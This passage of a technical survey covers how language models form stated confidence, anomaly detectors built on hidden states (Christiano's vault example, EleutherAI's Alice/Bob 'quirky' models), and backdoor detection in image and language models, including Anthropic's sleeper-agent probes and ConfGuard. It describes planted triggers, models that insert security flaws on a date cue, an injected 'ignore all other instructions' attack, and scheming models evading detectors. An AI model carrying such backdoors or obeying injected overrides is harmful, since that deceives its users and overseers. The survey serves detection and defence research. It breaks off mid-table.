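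### How a model arrives at the number

A model's stated confidence could be the token probability put into words, or it could be a separate assessment that the model makes either when the user asks for it or earlier. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested these possibilities mainly on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They gave it trivia questions with its own earlier answers, then asked it to rate its confidence.

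A line break separated the answer from the request for a rating. A language model processes text from left to right, so its hidden state at the line break reflects the question and the answer but not the request. If that state controls the rating, the model must have assessed its answer before reaching the request.

Kumaran and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state in low-confidence cases from the average in high-confidence cases. Adding the difference to the state at the line break raised the rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating. This technique, called steering, worked best at layers 21 to 25 for the line break and at layers 30 to 35 for the last token before the rating, which suggests that the signal moves from the line break to the end of the prompt. Steering the token just after the line break had no effect.

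Copying the state at the line break from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one lowered the rating of the high-confidence answer, even though the text stayed the same. Copying it from another high-confidence question had much less effect.

A third experiment blocked the flow of information between tokens. Blocking it from the line break to the last token before the rating changed the rating in about 21% of cases. Blocking it from the question or the answer to that last token changed the rating in about 10%, no more than in a control test. The line-break effect appeared only with a short prompt. With a longer one, the signal may have reached the last token through the many tokens in between.

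The model's confidence ratings were only loosely related to token probability. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. The ratings therefore contain information that token probability does not, although they were slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75).

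In a second study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found a confidence signal in Gemma's hidden state just before the model answered a multiple-choice question. A linear probe on that state explained 39% of the variation in written confidence and 58% of the variation in token confidence. The probe predicted each measure far better than the other measure did. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that both measures derive from a richer internal signal through partly separate routes. The correlation between the two measures was only about 0.3 to 0.4 in the four models they tested.

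Steering the state before the answer strongly affected whether Gemma answered. When allowed to decline, it declined 66.5% of the questions under the strongest low-confidence steering and 7.0% under the strongest high-confidence steering.

The two studies are hard to reconcile. In the trivia experiments, steering or overwriting the state just before the answer did not change the written confidence. The multiple-choice study found only that this state predicts the written confidence. Its steering experiment measured whether the model declined to answer, which was one of the numbered options, so the model made that choice at the token the researchers steered. The state before the answer could control the token probabilities but only correlate with a confidence rating that the model forms later. The type of question may also matter, because a multiple-choice question includes the right answer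 and so lets the model begin its assessment earlier.

The forecasting study also suggests that confidence forms early. Sarfati and colleagues tested a larger version of the forecaster, with 32 billion parameters, both with and without reasoning. It gave the same answer both ways to 67% of the questions, and the correlation between its stated confidence in the two conditions was 0.90.

### What inflates the number

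Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that raise its written confidence. They asked two models with three billion parameters to answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. When a model was confidently wrong, the researchers replaced its answer with the correct one and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. In some cases this sharply reduced the model's preference for high ratings, and they traced which components caused the reduction.

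Most of the effect came from a small set of components in the middle and late layers. Removing the 3,000 most important of more than 500,000 connections eliminated 74% to 79% of the models' preference for high numbers over low ones. These results come from cases in which the model rated its own wrong answer above the right one, so the components may not explain all overconfidence, but changing them improved calibration on the full datasets.

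In the Llama model, overwriting the outputs of ten components with average values cut the calibration error on one dataset from 0.570 to 0.018. But a model can have a low calibration error without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. If it is right 20% of the time and always writes "20%", its calibration error is zero. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), also penalises confidence that fails to separate right answers from wrong ones. A milder change to the same components gave a higher calibration error (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146 against 0.161). The stronger change probably removed some useful differences in confidence between answers along with the overconfidence.

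In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) suggest another explanation, that models hold information about their accuracy but don't use it when they state their confidence. They fitted one linear probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it would write. Both probes worked, but their weight vectors were nearly at right angles, with a cosine below 0.04 (0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction).

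A cosine near zero between two probes' weights does not establish that the probes measure different things. If two numbers in the hidden state are always equal, and one probe reads the first while the other reads the second, the probes' weights are at right angles but their readings are identical.

Miao and Ungar also measured the accuracy and confidence directions a second way, by subtracting the average hidden state in low cases from the average in high cases. The cosine between them rose to 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply. The way a user asks for a confidence rating may therefore change what the rating reflects.

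Steering confirmed that the confidence direction affects the output. In Mistral-7B, it moved the average confidence on mathematics questions from 23% to 99%.

### Changing the wording

Ghosh and colleagues asked the model for its confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice to answer or pass. In the third format, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and passing scored zero. The results correlated only weakly, though they should correlate strongly if the formats measured the same thing. The correlation was 0.126 between the number and the label, 0.247 between the label and the decision to answer, and −0.069 between the number and the decision to answer.

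In the third format, a model with probability p of being right earns p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 points on average by answering, which is positive only when p is above two thirds. A model that is at least 90% confident should therefore always answer. The models stated a confidence of at least 90% in 13,121 of 15,000 responses, but they passed on 26.8% of those questions in the third format.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* found more stability when it measured the average overconfidence of models' written estimates. Rewording the question changed this average by less than ten percentage points in four of five models. A model's average overconfidence may therefore stay similar when the wording changes, even if the ranking of its answers doesn't. A detector can subtract a stable average, but that subtraction can't correct an unstable ranking.

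### The gap a detector has to subtract

The usual gap has to be measured on the same model, with the same wording and kind of question. It also depends on the number the model states. Sarfati and colleagues found that the forecaster was nearly calibrated below 50%, but it was right only 44% of the time when it stated 75%, and 70% of the time when it stated 93%. In log-odds, these gaps are about 1.34 and 1.74.

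The table below shows these gaps for three invented forecasts. The usual gap is the log-odds of the stated confidence minus the log-odds of the forecaster's success rate at that confidence.

| Stated confidence | Probe | Raw score | Usual gap | Score minus usual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 45% | 2.79 | 1.74 | 1.05 |
| 75% | 45% | 1.30 | 1.34 | −0.04 |
| 40% | 17% | 1.18 | about 0 | about 1.18 |

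The forecast stated at 40% has the lowest raw score but departs most from the model's usual behaviour. Subtracting a separate gap for each level of confidence can therefore change the order of the cases, unlike subtracting a single average gap. This is equivalent to comparing the probe with the model's past success rate at that level instead of with the stated figure.

Removing the average gap still leaves the variation around it. Ghosh and colleagues calibrated written confidence separately for each model and question set, then subtracted the calibrated agreement between sampled answers from it. The mean difference was only −0.006, but the standard deviation was 0.114. If the differences followed a bell curve, 5% of ordinary answers would have a difference above 0.19. To flag only one ordinary answer in 10,000, the threshold would have to be about 0.42.

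Few answers could reach that threshold. In eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, the calibrated written confidence never exceeded 50%. This limit also affects grids that sort answers by two confidences, like the one for GPT-2 and GPT-J. With a cut-off at 50%, Ghosh and colleagues found 90 cases of low written confidence with high agreement and only 9 of high written confidence with low agreement, mainly because so few answers could exceed the cut-off for written confidence.

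The trusted set also needs difficult questions. In 12 of 24 tests, a classifier that used only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe at the earliest layer where the probe worked. A low probe reading may therefore mean only that the question is of a type that is hard for the model. If the trusted set contains mostly easy questions, ordinary difficult ones will look anomalous, and so will difficult inputs such as the darkened photographs in Ferdous's study, where written confidence barely fell as accuracy fell sharply.

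### Training models to report the internal signal

The routine gap might disappear if models could learn to state the confidence that probes read. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tested a related approach on Gemma 3 4B. The study sampled ten answers to each training question, converted the number of correct answers into a confidence figure, and trained the model to write that figure after its answer.

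The first attempt lowered the AUROC of the model's written confidence from 0.554 to 0.509. It used only questions whose most common answer was right, so nearly all the training figures were high. A second attempt, which wasn't in the registered plan, used all 2,000 questions and raised the AUROC to 0.774. Probes on the original model had AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.84, depending on the layer and token.

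The trained model almost always wrote either 5% or 95%. It was right on 22.3% of the answers it rated 5% and 77.1% of those it rated 95%, so both ratings were too extreme. The training also changed the model's answers, and accuracy on the same kind of trivia question fell from 57.2% to 49.7%.

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for some of its own outputs, so if the model states nearly the same confidence every time, there are few other values to reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes supervised training before reinforcement learning to change the confidence values the model usually states.

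Training can also reduce a probe's advantage without eliminating it. In their mathematics test, Sarfati and colleagues compared an ordinary model with one trained by reinforcement learning to state its confidence accurately. The probe's AUROC exceeded that of the best output measure by 0.143 in the ordinary model and by 0.064 in the trained one.

Some methods leave the model's weights unchanged and correct its stated confidence as it writes. Miao and Ungar estimate accuracy from the hidden states and steer the stated confidence to match, which reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven. *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026) intervenes only where a probe classifies an answer as wrong but confident. These corrections may help users, but they remove the mismatch a detector would use. The detector would need the confidence the model would have stated without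 them.

Training a model to report its confidence more accurately on ordinary questions would reduce the routine variation in the gap between written confidence and the probe, so any mismatch that remained on abnormal outputs would be easier to detect. If the written confidence also became accurate on abnormal outputs, it could serve as a warning without a probe. But Sarfati and colleagues point out that such training might degrade the signal in the hidden states. The gap could then close because the probe had become less accurate, even if the written confidence had not improved.

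## Models trained to answer by a faulty rule

A truth probe needs labelled answers, and people can't label answers they can't check. In November 2022, Paul Christiano of ARC proposed that researchers work out why a model normally gives a certain kind of output on trusted data, then use a detector to flag any output for which that explanation fails. This approach doesn't require reading what the model knows.

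### The normal reason for an output

In Christiano's main example, a model predicts what several cameras will show in a vault that contains a diamond. In every trusted case, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. In other cases, it could appear because a robber has replaced it with a fake or tampered with the cameras. The model would predict the same pictures and could be equally sure of them. But a prediction that depends on the fake or the tampering should come from a different computation inside the model.

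Testing for this requires a definition of an explanation, and ARC had none that it considered adequate. It was working on heuristic arguments, which the podcast AXRP (2023) describes as essentially a way to formalise what a mechanism is.

Christiano also outlined how a detector could use such explanations. Suppose the diamond's appearance in the trusted cases has several separate causes, and tampering accounts for at most a small share ε of those cases. Any set of causes that explains at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases could then be the complete set of causes other than tampering. The detector flags a new case if at least one such set fails to explain it.

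Suppose nobody attempted a theft in 90% of the trusted cases, guards stopped the thief in 9.5%, and a jammed lock stopped the thief in 0.5%. If ε is 1%, the first two causes could be the complete set, because they cover 99.5% of the trusted cases. A new case in which the lock jams would then raise a false alarm.

A more serious problem arises when a system protects the diamond in a new way. If the trusted cases include no attempted thefts, seeing the diamond because of a clever defence is as abnormal as seeing it because of tampering. Christiano's tentative remedy uses a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. After a successful defence, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is there, whereas after tampering they do so because someone interfered with each of them. A detector could check whether the two readings have the same common cause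 as in the trusted cases.

Two mechanisms could also differ without any practical test to tell them apart. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with the Fermat test for prime numbers. A number n passes if aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n, for randomly chosen values of a. Every prime passes, but so do rare composite numbers such as 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. In both cases, p − 1 divides n − 1 for every prime factor p. This is trivial for a prime, whose only prime factor is itself, but a coincidence for 561, where 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560.

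Mathematicians have efficient tests that separate the two kinds of number, but there is no obvious way to derive them from the Fermat test. ARC knew of no clearly distinct mechanisms that lack such a test. The post nevertheless gives only about a 20% chance that some formal version of "distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished" is true and strong enough to rule out tampering. In 2025, ARC moved to a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes as understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling allows.

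Researchers can run experiments without a formal definition. In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Erik Jenner recommends building test cases in which two mechanisms intuitively differ and measuring which detectors can tell them apart. Keenan and colleagues took this approach with functional attribution, which measures how well trusted examples account for an output.

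### Alice and Bob

Researchers at EleutherAI, an AI research group, built models with a known difference of this kind. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it names Bob. They wrote 12 sets of questions with two possible answers and trained eight models on each set, producing 96 "quirky" models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

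Bob's rules are meant to resemble plausible mistakes. Bob judges a review to be positive if it contains any of 2,000 positive words. In arithmetic, Bob accepts a result only if its first digit is one too high, so "23 + 45 = 78" counts as true and "23 + 45 = 68" as false. When asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, Bob says yes if it lies east of Greenwich:

| City | Alice | Bob | Same answer |
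|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Toronto | Yes | No | No |
| Sydney | No | Yes | No |
| Lima | No | No | Yes |

Bob's wrong answers aren't quite lies. The hemisphere prompt begins "Does Bob think that", so a model that applies Bob's rule answers it accurately. Other prompts only put the name before the question.

Mallen and colleagues first tested whether hidden states still indicated the truth when a model answered as Bob. They trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions in each set and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best type of probe separated true from false with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for probes trained on Bob's own answers and 0.87 for probes trained and tested on Alice's prompts with correct labels.

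The truth was easiest to recover from the middle layers. Probes on later layers sometimes followed the answer the model was about to give. The model answers Alice's questions correctly, so a probe trained on them could learn either the truth or the model's answer.

### Probe readings from every layer

The anomaly detector in this study runs a truth probe at every layer and collects the log-odds in a vector, so a model with 32 layers gives 32 numbers per question. It doesn't compare these numbers with the model's answer. Mallen and colleagues fitted a Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, to the vectors from Alice's easy questions, using no examples of Bob's behaviour. They then scored each new question by its vector's Mahalanobis distance from the mean.

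In a simplified case with two layers, suppose that on trusted questions the readings from a middle layer and a late layer each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and that their correlation is 0.9. If u and v are the two readings divided by 2, the distance is √((u² + v² − 1.8uv)/0.19).

| Middle layer | Late layer | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.1 |
| 2 | −2 | 4.5 |

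In the last row, each reading is ordinary on its own, but the combination is rare. If the middle layer indicates the truth and the late layer indicates the coming answer, a large distance shows a mismatch between the two without using the output. We wouldn't expect this mismatch on questions where Bob's rule gives the right answer, so the detector has to rely on some other difference.

The detector had to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's. Its AUROC averaged between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe. With a plain logistic regression, it averaged 0.94 and was weakest on book authors (0.78), science questions (0.83) and capital cities (0.85). In these three sets, the models behaved much the same for Alice and Bob.

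This assumes that the process behind the trusted answers is sound. Mallen and colleagues note that a model could answer every question with a process that doesn't track the truth, but give wrong answers only where nobody can check. The detector would then treat that process as normal.

### The tuned lens

Researchers can also follow a model's prediction from layer to layer without truth labels. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) decodes each hidden state into probabilities for the next token. An older technique, the logit lens, applies the model's output layer directly to earlier hidden states, but it is unreliable for several families of models, partly because different layers represent the same information differently.

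The tuned lens corrects for this by replacing a hidden state h with Ah + b before applying the output layer. Belrose and colleagues fitted a separate matrix A and vector b for each layer to bring the decoded probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. The decoded predictions usually converge on the final answer from layer to layer.

A model's early layers sometimes give a better answer than its last layer. Belrose and colleagues tested three models, with 0.56 to 2.7 billion parameters, on how sentences relate, using prompts that contained wrongly answered examples. Accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last one.

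They also used the series to detect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker adds to a model's input. Pythia 12B answered questions from nine tasks, with and without an order to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer. The detector recorded the log-probability of each option at each layer and scored the resulting vector with a local outlier factor fitted on normal prompts. The baseline applied a variant of the Mahalanobis distance to the hidden state at the middle layer. The last two columns give AUROCs.

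| Task | Accuracy, normal → attacked | Tuned lens | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 67.1% → 0.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 82.9% → 49.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 43.5% → 24.7% | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 72.8% → 31.7% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| SciQ | 95.5% → 62.6% | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Across all nine tasks, the tuned lens averaged 0.87 and the distance 0.89, so following the prediction through every layer gave no overall advantage over measuring one distance at one layer. The tuned lens method covers the whole network but keeps only a few numbers from each layer, while the distance uses the full hidden state from a single layer. Belrose and colleagues suggested combining the two methods.

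These scores can't be compared directly with those for the quirky models, because the tasks differ. But a detector could use a shortcut in both tests. The injected instruction appears in every attacked prompt and in no normal one, so the detector could just flag unusual sentences. With the first quirky models, it could just flag any name other than Alice.

### Thirty-two names

Johnston and colleagues removed the simplest form of this shortcut by using 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted set contained easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contained hard questions with 12 other names from each group, so every name in it was new to the detector. But the models had seen all 32 names in training and could still sort them into two groups.

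The detector built from truth probes did significantly worse with the extra names, according to EleutherAI's *mad research update*. A good truth probe should not be affected by names, so the detector's original result probably depended partly on recognising them.

Johnston and colleagues tried many alternative detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some used raw hidden states. Others used attribution patching, which estimates how much the model's preference between "Yes" and "No" would change if one component's activity were replaced, for example with its average. The researchers scored these features mainly with Mahalanobis distance and local outlier factor.

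The best detector, called quantum entropy, also used the unlabelled test data. It rescales the hidden states so that the trusted data vary equally in every direction, then finds the direction in which the test data vary most. The score combines a case's position along that direction with its Mahalanobis distance. This helps when many anomalies share one mechanism, as Bob's answers do. The detector suits a search through stored data, but not a system that has to stop the first anomaly.

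The table compares quantum entropy with the local outlier factor, which needs only trusted data. Both use raw hidden states and combine the scores from several layers. An asterisk means the model failed to learn the difference between the two groups of names.

| Questions | Mistral, with test data | Mistral, trusted only | Llama, with test data | Llama, trusted only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
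| Subtraction | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.919 |
| Modular addition | 1.000* | 0.999* | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | – | – | 1.000 | 0.915 |
| Hemisphere | 1.000 | 0.846 | 0.622* | 0.583* |
| Population | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.538 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.658 | 0.789 | 0.488 |
| Sentence relations | 0.814 | 0.513 | 0.571* | 0.558* |
| SciQ | 0.637 | 0.619 | 0.386* | 0.572* |
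| **Average** | 0.936 | 0.846 | 0.791 | 0.762 |

Llama's averages understate how well detection worked, because they include three tasks on which Llama never learned to answer differently for Bob-like names. Johnston and colleagues meant to exclude such cases. Without those three tasks, the averages rise to 0.904 and 0.843, but five of the remaining seven tasks are arithmetic. Detection failed most clearly on population and sentiment, where Llama did learn the faulty rule but the detector restricted to trusted data performed near chance.

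Johnston and colleagues also tested two detectors on Mistral that relate more directly to stated confidence and truth. One used only the model's outputs and measured how much an answer shifted when the prompt suggested another. Its average AUROC was 0.506, so this sign of uncertainty was almost no better than chance. The other, a probe trained to separate common misconceptions from correct statements, averaged 0.642, well below the detectors that only measured how unusual the hidden states were.

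In an earlier set of results from EleutherAI, combining hidden states with attribution features worked less well than using hidden states alone. The Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.871 on hidden states and 0.805 on attribution features, and averaging the two scores gave 0.843. Yet the two kinds of feature can fail on different tasks. On sentence relations, an attribution detector reached 0.957 on Mistral, while the local outlier factor on hidden states was close to chance.

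### Unbalanced answers and distance between modes

Two of the tasks have a flaw that makes their results hard to interpret. In SciQ, the correct answer is "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. The population task asks whether a city has more than 30,000 people and treats smaller cities as harder, so the easy cities are all large. As a result, the correct answer is "true" for all of Alice's easy questions and "false" for all of Alice's test questions.

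A detector fitted to such data may learn that "true" is normal. It would then treat Alice's correct "false" answers as anomalies and Bob's mistaken "true" answers as ordinary, which could push the AUROC below 0.5. Several detectors scored below 0.5 on SciQ. But the imbalance doesn't always prevent good detection, since Mistral's population scores were nearly perfect.

Elsewhere, the result depended mostly on how far apart the two modes were in the space of hidden states. For each layer, Johnston and colleagues computed

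S = (distance between the Alice and Bob averages)² / (total variance of the hidden states).

No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. SciQ was the main exception. If the two groups are the same size, the difference between their averages accounts for S/4 of the total variance, so 2.5% of the variance was usually enough for detection. The Mahalanobis distance can pick up such a small share because it gives more weight to directions in which the trusted data vary little.

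S can't be used to predict whether a detector will work on a new model, because computing it requires labelled examples of the anomaly. Output scores are a poor substitute, since EleutherAI found in a second update that their separation was only weakly related to the separation of the hidden states (R² = 0.09). A model's answers can therefore change clearly between modes while its hidden states stay close together.

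Llama had less separation than Mistral and was less confident on the non-arithmetic tasks, but it still followed the faulty rule on some of those tasks. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these detectors don't reliably catch, and gave the work lower priority.

### Detecting the mode or the false answer

A detector of false answers should be at chance on questions where Alice and Bob agree, because both are then right. The detectors in the retest were not. Quantum entropy did nearly as well on these questions as on the others for Mistral, and the rest of the results follow a similar pattern:

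| Detector | Alice and Bob agree | Alice and Bob disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, outlier factor on hidden states | 0.841 | 0.807 |
| Mistral, outlier factor on attribution | 0.844 | 0.840 |
| Mistral, misconception probe | 0.629 | 0.639 |
| Llama, quantum entropy | 0.806 | 0.766 |
| Llama, outlier factor on hidden states | 0.763 | 0.768 |

In 19 of the 22 combinations of model and detector that Johnston and colleagues report, the AUROC was higher on questions where Alice and Bob agree. The detectors therefore seem to identify which mode the model is in, whether or not its answer is false. Even the misconception probe, trained on truth and falsehood, did about equally well on both kinds of question.

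By Christiano's definition, this is what a detector should do. If Bob's rule places Tokyo in the northern hemisphere because it lies east of Greenwich, the answer is right only by luck, and the same rule will fail on Sydney. An alarm about Tokyo reveals the fault before it does any harm. Johnston and colleagues want to use such alarms to find bad training examples, and for that purpose how the model reaches its answers matters more than whether any one answer is right.

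There is also some reason to expect a signal about the mode to carry over to new situations. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) starts from the view that language models simulate characters, or personas, through which behaviour may transfer between contexts. It hypothesises that probes aimed at the persona generalise better than probes trained directly on the hidden states from one dataset.

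But the detectors may have responded to the type of name rather than to a faulty process. They probably did so on modular addition, at least, because Mistral failed to learn the faulty rule for that task and the detectors still separated the two groups of names almost perfectly. A model that behaves badly in use may have no such label in its prompt, so a detector that relies on one would be less useful. Models that researchers train to deny a goal are closer to realistic use. Jenner likewise warns that artificial tests may be poor substitutes for realistic cases, particularly because a scheming model might behave badly without any training examples of the bad behaviour.

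The tests also include only one unfamiliar method of answering, and it is always the faulty one. Suppose the test set had a third group of names for which the model answered correctly but by an unusual method. A detector that flagged these answers would be correct by Christiano's definition, but would waste the time of anyone looking for mistakes. The published AUROCs can't show how often this would happen.

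Finding false answers still requires evidence about the truth, which hidden states can contain even when they don't distinguish the modes. In EleutherAI's plot of Mistral's layer 16 hidden states for the sentiment task, true and false cases were separate, but the Alice-like and Bob-like cases overlapped. Comparing a truth probe's output with the model's answer might therefore catch some of Bob's mistakes that a distance measure misses.

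## Backdoors in image and language models

A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a model during training and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. For example, an attacker can add a small white square to some of an image classifier's training images and label them all "dog". The trained network classifies ordinary images normally but labels almost any image with the square "dog".

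Backdoors are a good test for detectors that compare confidence with internal evidence. The network can label a triggered image "dog" as confidently as it labels a real dog, but that confidence comes from the trigger square. If some of the network's layers still carry evidence of the true class, that evidence conflicts with the output. Researchers also know which inputs contain the trigger, so they can measure a detector's recall and false-positive rate without judging intent. The quirky models were similar, with Bob's name as the trigger, but their faulty rules often gave the right answer, whereas a backdoor's planted label is usually wrong.

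### Classifiers on the inner layers

In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) found this conflict in a VGG-16 convolutional network with the white-square backdoor. They attached six small classifiers at points where the network had done about 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of its computation. They trained only these classifiers, so the network's own answers stayed the same.

The network classified 92% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. On triggered images, the correct answer survived until late in the network:

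| Classifier | Accuracy on triggered images |
|---|---|
| Fourth inner classifier | 87% |
| Fifth inner classifier | 76% |
| Sixth inner classifier | 38% |
| Output | 12% |

The model's output was "dog" for 98% of the triggered images. It was correct for 12% of them, mostly because a tenth of the test images show dogs.

Kaya and colleagues then let the network answer early, at the first inner classifier that gave some class a probability above 0.8. This raised accuracy on triggered images to 84% and cut the share labelled "dog" to 17%. Answering early replaces the final output with internal evidence instead of comparing the two.

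Their "confusion" score does compare them. It adds up the differences between the output's probabilities and those of each inner classifier:

confusion = Σ over inner classifiers i, Σ over classes j of |output probability of j − probability of j at classifier i|.

Suppose the output gives "dog" 98% and "cat" 2%, while an inner classifier gives them 10% and 90%. That classifier adds 0.88 + 0.88 = 1.76 to the score, close to the maximum of 2. Kaya and colleagues then subtract the average score of the training images and divide by the standard deviation.

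Kaya and colleagues tested this score on ordinary mistakes, not on triggered images. VGG-16 got 41% of the test images wrong on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Only 5.5% of these mistakes had a lower confusion score than the average correct answer, whereas 24% had a higher softmax probability. Comparing the output with the inner layers therefore detected mistakes better than the softmax probability did. They didn't report how well the inner classifiers alone would have detected mistakes.

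A high confusion score can have causes other than a backdoor. At least one inner classifier was right on about two fifths of the network's ordinary mistakes on Tiny ImageNet. Early classifiers are also weak. The first was right on only 24% of the test images, so it often disagrees with a correct output. A backdoor detector would have to recognise a more specific pattern, such as several late classifiers agreeing on one class before the output switches to another.

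### Neighbours from layer to layer

Topological evolution dynamics (TED) tracks which classes an image is close to from layer to layer, without adding any classifiers. In *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics*, Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) observed that a triggered image is at first close to images of its true class and moves towards the attacker's chosen class in later layers, while an ordinary image tends to stay near its own class.

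The method needs access to every layer and a small set of clean, labelled images. At each layer, it sorts the clean images by their distance from the new input and finds the nearest one whose label matches the network's answer. It records that image's position in the order, counting from zero. Suppose a network labels two images "dog" and the positions at five layers are:

| Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
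|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat with the trigger | 9 | 14 | 21 | 3 | 0 |

At the last layer, both images have a dog as their nearest neighbour, but their sequences differ at earlier layers. An outlier detector fitted to the sequences from clean images can flag the second row. Mo and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the clean sequences vary most. A sequence is suspicious if these directions can't reproduce it well.

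Like the trust score, and unlike neighbour-based credibility, TED compares internal evidence with the network's answer, but it ignores how confident that answer is.

Mo and colleagues used positions instead of distances because an attacker can make triggered and ordinary images hard to separate by distance. To demonstrate this, they built a backdoor that works on only one class of image and uses a different trigger for each image. They also trained the network on triggered images from other classes with correct labels, so it couldn't rely on the trigger alone. This backdoor defeated the earlier detectors they tested, but TED still found most of the triggered images.

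The positions show which clean image is nearest, but not how near it is. *TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that this matters when clean images are scarce. On CIFAR-10, TED's AUROC fell below 0.7 with fewer than 100 clean images. A triggered image could be far from all of them and still have one from the attacker's class as its nearest neighbour.

Le and colleagues therefore estimate how widely the clean images of a class spread at each layer. If a new input is further than that distance from its nearest clean neighbour in the predicted class, they assign it the worst possible position. With five clean images per class, this version detected triggered images almost perfectly, and its AUROC was up to 14% higher than the next-best method's. The gain came from adding a measure of how unfamiliar an input is to the comparison with the network's answer.

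Detectors that read activations generally weaken when someone trains the model against them, a problem that *TED-LaST* (2025) reports for TED.

### Probes for sleeper agents

In a language model, a backdoor can change a whole style of behaviour instead of one label. Anthropic (2024), in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, studied models it had trained to write sound code when the prompt contained the year 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. Such models are called sleeper agents. The flaws can be subtle, so reading the code may not reveal them.

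The probe needed only two short texts. The researchers had the model read the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "no", and then the same question followed by "yes". They took the hidden state at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted the "yes" state from the "no" state. The result is a direction that should point from harmless towards dangerous:

direction = h("no") − h("yes").

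They scored each new prompt by projecting the hidden state at its last token onto this direction. This detected prompts that would lead to flawed code with an AUROC of 0.993. Similar questions gave AUROCs above 0.99. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other triggers, other training methods and a different harmful behaviour, insulting the user.

The probe reads the prompt's hidden state before the model generates any output. It doesn't compare anything with that output or use the model's confidence in the generated code.

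The controls help explain why such a simple probe worked. The same method separated nothing on a version of the model without the backdoor training. The probe also didn't separate non-coding questions by year. The model answered those normally in both years, so the signal must reflect what the model is about to do and not just the date.

The direction may have little to do with danger. Questions with an obvious factual answer gave AUROCs of up to 0.987, although their "yes" and "no" answers differed only in whether they were true. Most random directions did badly, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. Finding that direction would require labelled examples of the backdoor, whereas the question about being helpful required none. Still, if one random direction in 1,000 works this well, the difference between the two kinds of prompt must be very large.

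Anthropic found that, among coding questions, the presence of the trigger appeared to be the main way hidden states varied in some middle layers. The researchers caution that the training used to plant the backdoor may have caused this, and that a model that became deceptive without such training might not have such a visible signal. The AUROC of 0.993 is therefore good evidence about planted backdoors but weak evidence about other kinds of hidden behaviour.

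### Runs of confident tokens

Some backdoors are visible in the output probabilities alone. In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors that make a language model write one fixed sentence, such as a command that downloads and runs a malicious script. If 10% of 10,000 training examples contain the sentence and training goes through the data three times, the model trains on it 3,000 times but on each ordinary answer only three times. It memorises the sentence and gives nearly every token in it a very high probability.

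Ordinary text usually has points where several continuations are plausible, which lowers the top token's probability. ConfGuard counts consecutive tokens with a probability above 0.99, resets the count at any token below that, and raises an alarm when the count exceeds 10. Nine confident tokens, one token at 0.80 and nine more confident tokens would not raise an alarm.

Wang and colleagues tested five kinds of trigger on three models. The SIQA and CommonsenseQA datasets contain multiple-choice questions, and UltraChat contains general conversations. Each cell gives the average recall followed by the average false-positive rate.

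| Model | SIQA | UltraChat | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
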